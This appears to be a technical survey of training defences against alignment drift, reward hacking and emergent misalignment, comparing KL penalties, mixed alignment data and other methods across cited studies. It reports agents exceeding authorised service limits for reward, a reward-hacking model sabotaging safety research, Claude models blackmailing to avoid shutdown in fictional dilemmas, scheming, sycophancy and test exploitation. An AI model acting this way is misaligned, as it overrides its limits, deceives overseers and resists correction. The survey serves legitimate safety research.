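An anchoring penalty requires only a policy that designers trust, even if they can't say exactly what makes it trustworthy, whereas mixed training requires examples or a scorer that express the intended behaviour. If these are good enough, mixed training can improve on the earlier policy. It can also cover situations that the task prompts leave out, while an ordinary KL penalty is computed only on responses to those prompts.

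Mixing in extra data overlaps with using an anchoring penalty when the data comes from the reference policy, because training on that policy's outputs amounts to a forward KL penalty on those prompts.

### Which signal wins

Let g_task and g_align be the gradients of the two objectives, and w the weight on alignment. The update follows g_task + w · g_align. For a small step, alignment improves if

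w · |g_align| + |g_task| · cos φ > 0,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. Below 90 degrees, every update improves both objectives. At 120 degrees, where the cosine is −0.5, and with gradients of equal length, alignment improves if w is above 0.5 and the task improves if w is below 2, so any weight in between makes progress on both. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no weight can improve both.

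In an interleaved batch, the share of alignment data sets its weight w relative to the task data, so a 5% share gives w = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If the alignment and task gradients are 120 degrees apart, alignment improves only when its gradient is more than 9.5 times as long as the task gradient. A small share therefore has little effect when the task reward pushes strongly and steadily against alignment, but it can still change behaviour that the task reward barely affects.

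The size of the alignment gradient also depends on how the policy already behaves. A pass-or-fail alignment prompt that the policy nearly always passes contributes little, as does a task it nearly always solves. The prompt contributes more once the policy starts to drift. An imitation loss keeps pulling the policy toward the training examples whether or not the policy has drifted.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows how a minority of the training data can determine an agent's behaviour when the rest doesn't counteract it. The experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning in simulated workflows. In one, an agent completes computing jobs and may send requests to an outside service up to an authorised limit stated in its instructions. The agent can exceed this limit, and doing so produces more genuine work and more reward.

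In one run, the agent could gain reward by breaking the rules in only about 25% of the training tasks. In the others, it had broader permission, so high reward and the rules did not conflict. At an early comparison point, this agent gained reward from a violation in 18.8% of test attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent whose training tasks all contained the conflict. But after 128 updates, its rate had reached 97.9%. The tasks without a conflict apparently gave the agent no reason to respect a limit, so including them only delayed the violations.

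### How large a second reward has to be

Shen also trained agents with a combined reward that subtracted a penalty λ if the agent broke a rule at any point in the task. The optimal policy complies only if

λ > best reward with a violation − best reward without one.

If the agent can earn a reward of 0.9 by breaking a rule and 0.6 by complying, a penalty λ of 0.2 still leaves the violation with the higher reward, while a penalty of 0.4 makes compliance better. The penalty must be larger if the detector is unreliable. If it catches only half of all violations, λ has to exceed 0.6.

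The table shows results for the outside-service task with λ = 1. Work is the share of the maximum that the agent could complete.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Task completed without a violation, strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work, strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
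| Work, broader permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The agent trained with the penalty did less work under the strict limit than the agent trained on task reward alone, because much of the second agent's extra work was unauthorised. The penalised agent used the service when it had broader permission, so it had not simply learned to avoid it.

Some of this carried over to different rules. In 32 new tasks, a project's owner changed the evidence and approval requirements partway through. The agent trained with the penalty completed these without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone. The penalty was less effective when Shen introduced it after an agent had already learned to break the rules. Violations became less common but did not disappear.

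These environments recorded every violation exactly. A learned judge of aligned behaviour makes mistakes, so including its scores in the reward gives the policy a second proxy to exploit.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

A program can't check much of what designers want, such as honesty about uncertainty, because it leaves no exact record. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether interleaving a small share of conversations into training could improve such behaviour well beyond those conversations.

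They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Given a trait and a domain, a language model generated a realistic conversation and criteria for judging the reply. In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, but the brightness is built into the firmware. The criteria favour a plan that avoids updating the whole fleet, sets clear conditions for stopping, and states the remaining risk.

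The researchers then trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute. They trained one on OpenAI's standard data mixture. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the new conversations and rewarded the beneficial traits.

On unseen conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 with standard training to 0.607. The more important test used 53 public and internal evaluations that the researchers had not built for this experiment, covering deception, reward exploitation, health advice and other subjects. The model with the 5% swap did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

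#### Training on health and testing elsewhere

Some of these evaluations covered the same domains as the training conversations, so the researchers trained another model whose 5% came only from health conversations. They tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and it beat the baseline on 17, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. On impossible programming tasks, where the only way to pass is to exploit the tests, it scored 0.400 for avoiding exploits, and the baseline scored 0.136. The gain on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, was not significant.

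The reverse experiment excluded all health and science conversations from the 5%, and the model still improved on health evaluations. Both results resemble emergent misalignment in the opposite direction.

In another control, the researchers kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven had improved significantly under the original reward. The difficult situations in these conversations had little effect by themselves, so the improvement depended on what the scorer rewarded.

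#### Refusals and other explanations

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on questions that neither refused. The new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

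However, seven of those 20 evaluations tested traits the researchers had trained. Without those seven, the average gain falls to about 0.06. It was close to zero on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning, so refusals may explain part of the improvement there.

The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, which should be harder to recognise as tests, and the model improved on 14 of these. But the average gain was only 3.6 points, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that test recognition contributed.

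The training did not appear to reduce the model's abilities. Its score on a software engineering test rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, though it is not obvious why conversations about good judgement would improve programming. Some of that gain may come from chance differences between two training runs. The error bars on the alignment results cover variation between test questions, not between repeated runs.

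Bad behaviour remained common despite the improvements. The misalignment rate fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on a test of scheming and from 91.3% to 67.8% on a test of deceptive tool use. Both tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

Jagadeesh and colleagues say it is still unclear how training on these traits affects behaviour elsewhere. The evaluations may depend on some of the same underlying tendencies as the training data, such as honesty, which would make them less independent than they look. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis, since it would also explain why a small amount of training has a large effect. They also have not isolated what makes the model more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning in general might have this effect.

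### Where chat-based safety training fell short

Good behaviour does not always carry over so widely. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information on how to exploit programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where such exploits worked. The model learned to use them, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

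The researchers then tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback on ordinary chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools. Three measures were effective: preventing the exploits, using more varied prompts in safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting.

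A developer who tested the repaired model only in chats would have concluded that the repair had worked. Neither the training prompts nor these tests covered settings other than chat, so neither exposed the remaining problem.

Several differences could explain why OpenAI's health conversations influenced programming behaviour while the chat prompts did not repair agentic behaviour. OpenAI's researchers built their conversations around conflicts between values and wrote specific criteria for each one. They also added the conversations during training, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues were repairing a model that had already learned to exploit its reward, and Shen's results suggest that repair is harder than prevention. But the models, rewards and tests all differed too, and no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

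### Linking loosely judged answers to checkable ones

Wider coverage often adds situations that are hard to judge. A program can grade a multiple-choice question about a harmful request, but if the same request arrives inside a role-play, the reply is open-ended and usually needs a model as judge, which the policy may learn to fool.

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train on both versions of a request and add a term that links their scores. They call the method Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). Its "anchors" are the checkable prompts. Unlike the KL penalty, the added term does not anchor the policy to an earlier one.

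An older method, V-REx, penalises the variance between the two scores. Let R_c be the average error on checkable prompts and R_o the average error on open ones. The loss is then

L = ½(R_c + R_o) + (λ/4) · (R_c − R_o)².

Training can shrink the second term by improving the worse side or by damaging the better one. The slope of the loss with respect to R_c is

½ − (λ/2) · (R_o − R_c).

If R_c is 0.1 and R_o is 0.5, this slope is 0.3 at λ = 1. Training still reduces errors on checkable prompts, but only 60% as strongly as it would without the penalty. At λ = 5 the slope is −0.5, so making more errors on those prompts lowers the loss. In general, the penalty worsens performance on checkable prompts when λ times the gap is greater than 1.

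AIR replaces the variance with

(R_o − R̂_c)²,

where R̂_c has the current value of R_c but counts as a constant when the program computes the gradient. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. The penalty then acts only on the open prompts. If the open answers score lower than the checkable ones, it strengthens training on them. If they score higher, it treats the surplus as a sign that the policy is fooling the judge, and makes those answers less likely.

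This works well only if equal scores mean roughly equal quality in both formats. If the open version of a question is easier, the penalty discourages good answers. Both kinds of prompt also share a network, so training on one can still affect the other indirectly.

#### Results on reworded requests

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. For GRPO, the table shows their strictest measure, which is the share of problems on which the model answered every version correctly. New problems came from different models and procedures than the training problems.

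| Test | GRPO alone | With variance penalty | With AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, similar to training | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, new | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning, new | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, new | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

All three models trained on the same groups of prompts, so including checkable versions in the batch did not by itself make behaviour consistent. The explicit link between the scores accounted for most of the difference. The variance penalty was most harmful in safety and moral reasoning, where judging is least reliable, as the slope calculation would suggest. With a different training algorithm, however, AIR lowered the result on new mathematics problems from 54.9% to 51.3%.

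In a harsher test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open safety prompts with a program that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". The model given ordinary training learned to produce these phrases but did badly when a strict judge scored its answers. The model trained with AIR also learned to produce them, but its answers remained much safer. A reliable signal on some prompts can therefore partly make up for a very poor one on others.

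The method needs a checkable version of each situation, which may be hard to write for a long task with tools. A model that picks the right option in a question about sabotage could still commit sabotage while working on code, and these experiments did not test agents doing that kind of work.

### Choosing the mixture

In OpenAI's experiment, 5% alignment data was enough, but the experiment tested no other shares, so 1% might have worked nearly as well. The right share depends on how strongly the task reward pushes against the alignment data, which a pilot run can estimate by comparing the two gradients. A short pilot may still be misleading. In Shen's run with 25% conflict tasks, most of the violations appeared after a short pilot would have ended. If the task reward directly rewards bad behaviour, a penalty on the task itself is more reliable than adding more prompts from outside the task.

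It is less clear how closely the alignment data should resemble the situations at risk. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), the study compared two sets of training text. One contained about 85 million tokens of staged temptations very similar to the test. The other contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The smaller set matched the larger one on the test and did better on a separate assessment of alignment.

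MacDiarmid and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on distant data alone. A practitioner could train on varied situations that require judgement, add some agentic tasks if the model will work as an agent, and hold out other agentic tasks for testing. If the training data closely resembles the test, a good score is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to handle only that kind of scenario.

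Alignment data can come from outside text, such as pretraining data, or from the model's own outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns that mixing in pretraining data could make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contains it, and suggests filtering out toxic text. When the model writes its own answers and a scorer rewards the good ones, training addresses mistakes that the model actually makes. FATE, a method that *Beyond Task Completion* attributes to Yin, Li and Wang, applies the same idea to supervised training. It turns an agent's own failures into examples of how to correct them, then filters the examples for security, usefulness and excessive refusal.

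Rewarding a model's own answers can't teach it a behaviour it almost never produces. A practitioner could first train the model on written examples, then switch to a reward once it produces the behaviour often enough to learn from its own attempts.

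## Anchors and mixed data compared on the same tasks

Few researchers have tested anchoring penalties and mixed training on the same model and task, and most who did used supervised fine-tuning. These supervised experiments are good evidence of how well each defence limits the side effects of imitating new text, but weaker evidence of what happens when a policy keeps finding new ways to exploit a reward.

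### One set of alignment examples, used in different ways

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods of teaching a model something new without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The first task was to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to give harmful medical advice while still answering all other questions as well as before. The harmful advice stands in for behaviour that is useful in one job but dangerous in general, such as seeking a little power, which a model that manages workers might need to do.

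The alignment data consisted of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixed training added an imitation loss on these examples to the task loss, sometimes with extra weight. The KL penalty added b times the average KL(π ‖ π_ref), measured on the alignment examples and not on the medical ones. A third method penalised the squared distance between the internal activations of the trained and original models on the same examples. Gradient projection removed the part of each task gradient that lay along the alignment gradient:

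g = g_task − (g_task · g_align / |g_align|²) · g_align.

If the task gradient is (3, 1) and the alignment gradient is (1, 0), removing the part of the task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient leaves (0, 1), so a small task update doesn't change the loss on the alignment data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of better and worse answers and raised the probability of the better one relative to the reference model. The last two methods, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, restricted the directions in which the weights could move, and both did poorly.

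Plain mixing slightly lowered alignment on general questions. Giving the alignment examples more weight raised it, but the model learned less of the medical task. Every method involved this trade-off, and the KL penalty and DPO balanced it best. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the balance further.

In the second task, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters learned to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer that was always correct and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics but also more sycophantic. It confirmed users' false claims more often, even about capital cities and medicine, and even when it answered correctly if asked directly. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

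Gradient projection gave the best combination of outcomes in this task, and the KL and activation penalties also looked promising. Results varied widely across six random seeds, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Only alignment data about divisors prevented sycophancy about divisors.

#### Why the KL penalty got more from the same data

Suppose the original model gives three possible next words at some point in an alignment example probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the example uses the third. Imitation raises the third word's probability even if the model hasn't drifted, and the loss is lowest when that probability reaches 100%. The KL penalty is zero when the model keeps the original probabilities, and it pulls the model back toward them if they change. The penalty uses the example only as context and takes its target from the original model, which supplies a probability for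 every possible next word.

A small set of examples therefore provides much more information about the original model when used for a KL penalty than when used for imitation. The penalty is also harder to satisfy by memorising the examples. A model trained by imitation can learn the style of 300 answers and still change its behaviour on other questions.

A commenter on the study was surprised by the gap between the two methods. The commenter argued that if the original model had written the alignment answers, a KL penalty would be much like adding more of those answers to the mixture. Mathematically, imitating the reference policy's own outputs does amount to a forward KL penalty. In the example above, the third word would appear in 10% of samples, so on average imitation would leave its probability at 10%. The equivalence requires many samples, though, and a model can still memorise a few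 hundred fixed answers.

Azarbal and colleagues replied that the gap probably arose because the original model had not written the answers they used. They agreed that repeating the experiment with the model's own answers would be valuable.

The commenter also asked how helpful, honest and harmless examples could make a model less aligned. The researchers explained that the examples came from a preference dataset, and that some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the rejected ones. Even good examples can make a model less aligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on behaviour that was appropriate in one context raised misalignment on gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. The tests used contexts where the same behaviour was inappropriate, so they show the effect is possible but not that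 it caused the result in the medical task.

#### A colouring game

Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the overfitting in a simpler setting. They taught the Gemma model a rule for colouring points on a plane based on each point's position and an accompanying word or random string. The words came from categories such as foods, animals and emotions. The model learned the rule perfectly. They then reversed the colours for words expressing positive emotions and fine-tuned the model on those words alone. Its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

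Adding examples with a single food word restored the right colours for that word, but not for other foods. With five words from one category, the improvement usually spread to other categories, although words for negative emotions rarely helped outside their own. A single random string restored much of the accuracy on other strings. More varied alignment data seems to help, but it is hard to predict which examples will protect which behaviour.

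### Five defences for a fine-tuning service

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain faults that are hard to spot. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defences that a company could apply to every such training run. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples.

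The first defence was a KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data itself, with b = 0.1. The second, an activation-distance penalty called LDIFS, adds

λ · ‖h − h_ref‖²

to the loss, where h and h_ref are the internal activations of the trained and original models at every fifth layer.

Persona-vector steering pushes the model toward the unwanted trait during training. The researchers had the original model answer questions under an "evil" instruction and a "helpful" one, and took the difference between its average activations as the evil persona vector. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Suppose fitting the bad examples requires a shift of 1 along this direction. If the vector supplies 0.9, training has to produce only the remaining 0.1 by changing the weights, so only that small shift is left when the vector is removed.

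Inoculation prompting takes a similar approach through the model's instructions. During fine-tuning, the instructions read "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which makes the bad examples less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model's default behaviour to change. The trained model then runs without that instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training of its Claude models, but that certain cues can still trigger misalignment after inoculation prompting or data mixing.

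The fifth defence interleaved the bad examples with ordinary instructions and good answers from WildGuardMix, a public dataset. This added about 270 examples, or 5%, to the data.

#### Results on four criteria

Kaczér and colleagues wanted a defence that would prevent broad misalignment, keep answers coherent, and let the model learn both harmless tasks and the narrow bad behaviour. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

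The table's first three result columns show averages over the four bad datasets. The remaining columns show accuracy on two harmless tasks. In one, arithmetic operators have new meanings, so 4 + 2 might equal 8. The other consists of questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Narrow bad behaviour | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese questions |
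|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Activation distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
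| Selected interleaving, refusals removed | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty prevented most broad misalignment, but the model learned about half as much of the narrow behaviour and none of the redefined arithmetic. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, so the penalty does not generally stop a model from learning unfamiliar material. The difficulty seems to arise when the new answer contradicts one to which the original model assigns high probability.

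The penalty's strength controls the trade-off. On the medical data, b = 0.03 left broad misalignment at 10.3% and narrow bad advice at 52.5%, about the same as without a defence. With b = 0.1, the rates were 1.6% and 35.8%, and with b = 0.3 they were 0% and 6.6%.

The activation-distance penalty had almost no effect on misalignment. Changing its strength by a factor of 100 made no clear difference, so it may have been too weak across that whole range. The similar penalty in Azarbal and colleagues' sycophancy task used alignment data instead of task data, which may also explain why it worked better.

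The comparison has to include coherence because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. With weak persona steering on the code data, for instance, only 0.7% of answers were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent. Stronger steering avoided this problem.

#### Choosing examples by their perplexity gap

The last row of the table uses alignment examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than the original model does. The loss of an answer is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. Kaczér and colleagues score an example by

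s = (L_mis − L_ref)/(L_ref + ε).

L_ref is the answer's loss under the original model, L_mis is its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small positive constant. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset the defence would be applied to.

Suppose an answer has a loss of 0.8 under the original model, and 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 under three misaligned ones. The misaligned losses average 1.2, so with ε = 0.1 the score is (1.2 − 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.1), or 0.44. An answer about boiling an egg might have a loss of 0.80 under the original model and an average of 0.82 under the misaligned ones, for a score of 0.02. The first answer is more useful because its loss rises more as the model becomes misaligned, so training on it does more to counter the misalignment. The constant ε keeps very short answers from dominating the ranking. A very short answer with losses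 of 0.02 and 0.06 would score 2 without ε but only 0.33 with it.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made answers to general questions less coherent. So the researchers removed answers that had words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

With 5% extra data, selecting examples by the score alone worked no better than selecting them at random. Broad misalignment averaged 2.3% with the score and 2.2% with random selection, and fell to 1.0% only when the researchers also removed refusals. With 20% extra data, the score alone cut misalignment from 1.2% to 0.5%. Selection had a clearer benefit for coherence at 20%, where answers were incoherent 30% of the time with random examples and 13% with selected examples without refusals. Most of these figures come from a single run per dataset, so small differences are not reliable.

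Selection takes little compute once the misaligned models exist. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs.

#### The reinforcement-learning runs

Kaczér and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems. They measured only how well the model learned in these runs, not whether it became misaligned. Without a defence, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 91.0% with inoculation prompting and 91.3% when supervised batches of alignment data, 5% of the total, alternated with the reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, it reached 87.7% at b = 0.1 but only 61.3% at b = 1, lower than before training.

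Persona-vector steering failed in this setting. Accuracy was 66.0% with weak steering and 38.3% with the strength used in the supervised experiments. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning supplies the training text, whereas in reinforcement learning the steered model writes its own attempts. If the vector makes those attempts bad, few of them earn a reward and the model has little to learn from. A defence that works well in supervised fine-tuning may therefore fail in reinforcement learning.

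### Why the two studies favour different defences

Azarbal and colleagues found that a KL penalty beat mixing, while Kaczér and colleagues preferred mixing with selected examples. The findings differ mainly because the two groups applied the KL penalty to different data. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the medical training data, which discourages every change to the model's medical advice, including the one the researchers wanted. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to general alignment data, which protects behaviour elsewhere while leaving the medical advice free to change.

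*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* supports this explanation. Its models, trained with a KL penalty that preserved behaviour outside medicine, gave bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on general questions. They may become broadly misaligned if training continues without the penalty, since *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found the broadly misaligned solution more stable than the narrow one.

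The two groups also mixed in similar amounts of different data. About 270 random examples from WildGuardMix reduced broad misalignment on the medical data from 19.8% to 4.4%, but Azarbal and colleagues saw no improvement from about 300 helpful, honest and harmless examples. Mixing worked better when they used a more varied safety dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a third test, in which adding unrelated chat data reduced misalignment only slightly and the subject of the bad training data mattered far more.

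Kaczér and colleagues ran part of the experiment that the commenter had prompted. They had the original model write new answers to random WildGuardMix prompts and interleaved those instead of the dataset's own answers. With 5% extra data, broad misalignment averaged 2.4%, about the same as with the dataset's answers, but incoherence fell from 18.5% to 12.9%. At least with this dataset, the source of the answers therefore affected coherence but not misalignment. A full test of the commenter's argument would compare the model's answers with a KL penalty on the same prompts. Neither group tried a KL penalty on examples chosen by perplexity gap, which would combine the two approaches.

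Superficial features of the datasets may explain some of the differences. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after training on very few aligned examples, but much of this recovery depended on response length. A fair comparison of defences should therefore match the length and format of good and bad answers.

The ranking also depends on whether designers want the model to learn the narrow behaviour. Both groups counted learning it as a success. But if the bad examples are a mistake, or a faulty reward is teaching the policy an exploit, designers would prefer a defence that also blocks the narrow behaviour. In the experiments, selected interleaving left that behaviour fully intact, while the KL penalty on task data cut it by almost half.

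### Drift during ordinary task training

Most task training involves no deliberately bad examples. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' alignment changes when they learn to solve maths problems or write programs. The researchers trained four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept shutdown.

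Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions changed the alignment scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning with programs that checked the answers. Each method produced 60 comparisons with the original models, one for each model and aspect of alignment. A statistical test with a margin of 5 points showed a clear shift in 18 of the 60 comparisons for supervised fine-tuning and three of the 60 for reinforcement learning. The three reinforcement learning shifts were all in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training but much more prone to making up facts.

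These averages ignore the direction of the change. After supervised fine-tuning, the changes were about equally harmful and beneficial overall, so 4.96 points of drift does not mean alignment became 4.96 points worse.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement learning runs also used a lower learning rate, fewer updates and a small KL penalty (b = 0.005), and each configuration had only one run. The results show that reinforcement learning with accurate rewards can improve performance in mathematics or programming with little side effect, but they don't test whether an agent can resist a reward that favours bad behaviour.

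#### Adding an anchor to supervised fine-tuning

Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of two 3-billion-parameter models. The table covers 112 more detailed measures across both models and both tasks.

| KL coefficient b | Average change | Measures clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 |

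A weak penalty made little difference, while the strongest one halved the average change. It reduced beneficial changes along with harmful ones.

Stopping early would not have prevented much of the drift. In one model learning mathematics, the instruction-following score had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested and by 11.8 points at the end. Sycophancy sometimes increased early on and then partly declined, but the model's internal activations kept moving away from those of the original.

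The researchers also tested whether they could detect drift from the model's activations. For each of seven concepts, they measured the distance between the model's average activations on opposite examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. The correlation was negative for some concepts, so designers who used this distance to monitor drift would have to calibrate it separately for each behaviour.

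### Rehearsal, KL penalties and safer task data

Instead of adding a penalty or alignment data, designers can choose which task examples to train on. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, select examples that improve the task while changing the model little on a set of reference prompts. For a small change Δθ in the weights, they estimate the drift on those prompts as

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

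where F is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how strongly a move in each direction changes the model's output probabilities. When limits on both the drift and the size of the update constrain the choice, the best update is proportional to

−(F + αI)⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the task loss, I is the identity matrix, and a smaller α puts more weight on avoiding drift.

Suppose two directions help the task equally, but moving along the first causes 25 times as much drift. With α = 1, the formula divides the first component of the gradient by 26 and the second by 2. Compared with an ordinary gradient step of the same length, this update gives 76% of the improvement with 9% of the drift. SAFE-DRIFT then looks for a set of training examples whose combined gradient is close to this update, and trains on them in the usual way.

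#### Rehearsal on programming

Jung and colleagues compared SAFE-DRIFT with rehearsal, which mixes reference examples into the training data. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2-7B on programming examples, using sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical endings as reference data. SAFE-DRIFT raised the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt by 13.2 points, and the fine-tuned model had a KL divergence of 0.013 from the original model on held-out reference data.

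The rehearsal runs added reference sentences to training sets chosen by three other selection methods. With 10% rehearsal, programming improved by 1.9 to 5.2 points, compared with 11.6 to 12.2 points without it, and the divergence was 0.015 to 0.020. Raising rehearsal to 20% increased the divergence for all three methods.

More reference data caused more drift, probably for the same reason as in the medical task: imitating text from outside sources can move a model away from its own earlier behaviour. Rehearsal might have worked better with sentences that the original model had written.

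#### KL penalties on medical questions

The KL penalty did better than rehearsal had, although Jung and colleagues tested it on different tasks. They trained a model on medical exam questions and used tests of truthfulness and social bias as the reference. With a penalty on reference data, two of the other selection methods improved medical accuracy by 2.1 and 3.0 points and the average reference score by 0.7 and 0.9. SAFE-DRIFT improved medical accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered the reference score by 3.5. Its KL divergence was 4.0, compared with 2.0 and 1.5 for the penalised methods. The differences in medical accuracy were small compared with the variation between runs, so the KL penalty looks like the better choice here.

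In a third experiment, on emotional-support conversations, the researchers chose the penalty strength by testing both task and reference performance. The best strength was zero for both methods because ordinary fine-tuning had already improved the reference scores.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Jung and colleagues doubt that their analysis would hold for reinforcement learning, because it assumes small updates, while reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point.

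### Choosing a defence

The table summarises the evidence from these comparisons. Most of the entries depend on supervised experiments with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

| Defence | What it needs | What it prevents | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on task data | A trusted reference policy | Most broad misalignment, and part of the narrow bad behaviour | The model may not learn tasks that contradict the reference | The task score hardly rises, or behaviour changes on other prompts while the measured KL stays low |
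| KL penalty on alignment data | A trusted reference policy and varied prompts | Changes in situations similar to those prompts | Extra computation on the alignment data, and some task performance at high strength | Behaviour stays the same on the alignment prompts but changes elsewhere |
| Activation-distance penalty | Access to internal activations | Almost nothing on task data, and possibly some sycophancy on alignment data | Extra memory | Misalignment is as common as without the penalty |
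| Gradient projection | Alignment data with a reliable gradient | Some sycophancy in one small model | A second gradient for each update | The loss on alignment data stays low, but new questions get bad answers |
| Randomly chosen alignment data | Good answers to varied prompts | Anything from almost nothing to most broad misalignment, depending on the data | Slightly longer training, and often less coherent answers | The model imitates the examples but misbehaves or rambles on new questions |
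| Alignment data chosen by perplexity gap | A large pool of examples and several misaligned models | Most broad misalignment, but not the narrow behaviour | A single round of scoring and slightly longer training | General tests look good while the narrow behaviour remains |
| Persona-vector steering | A vector for the unwanted trait | Most broad misalignment in supervised fine-tuning | Less narrow learning, and no successful learning in the reinforcement-learning test | The reward collapses, or answers become incoherent |
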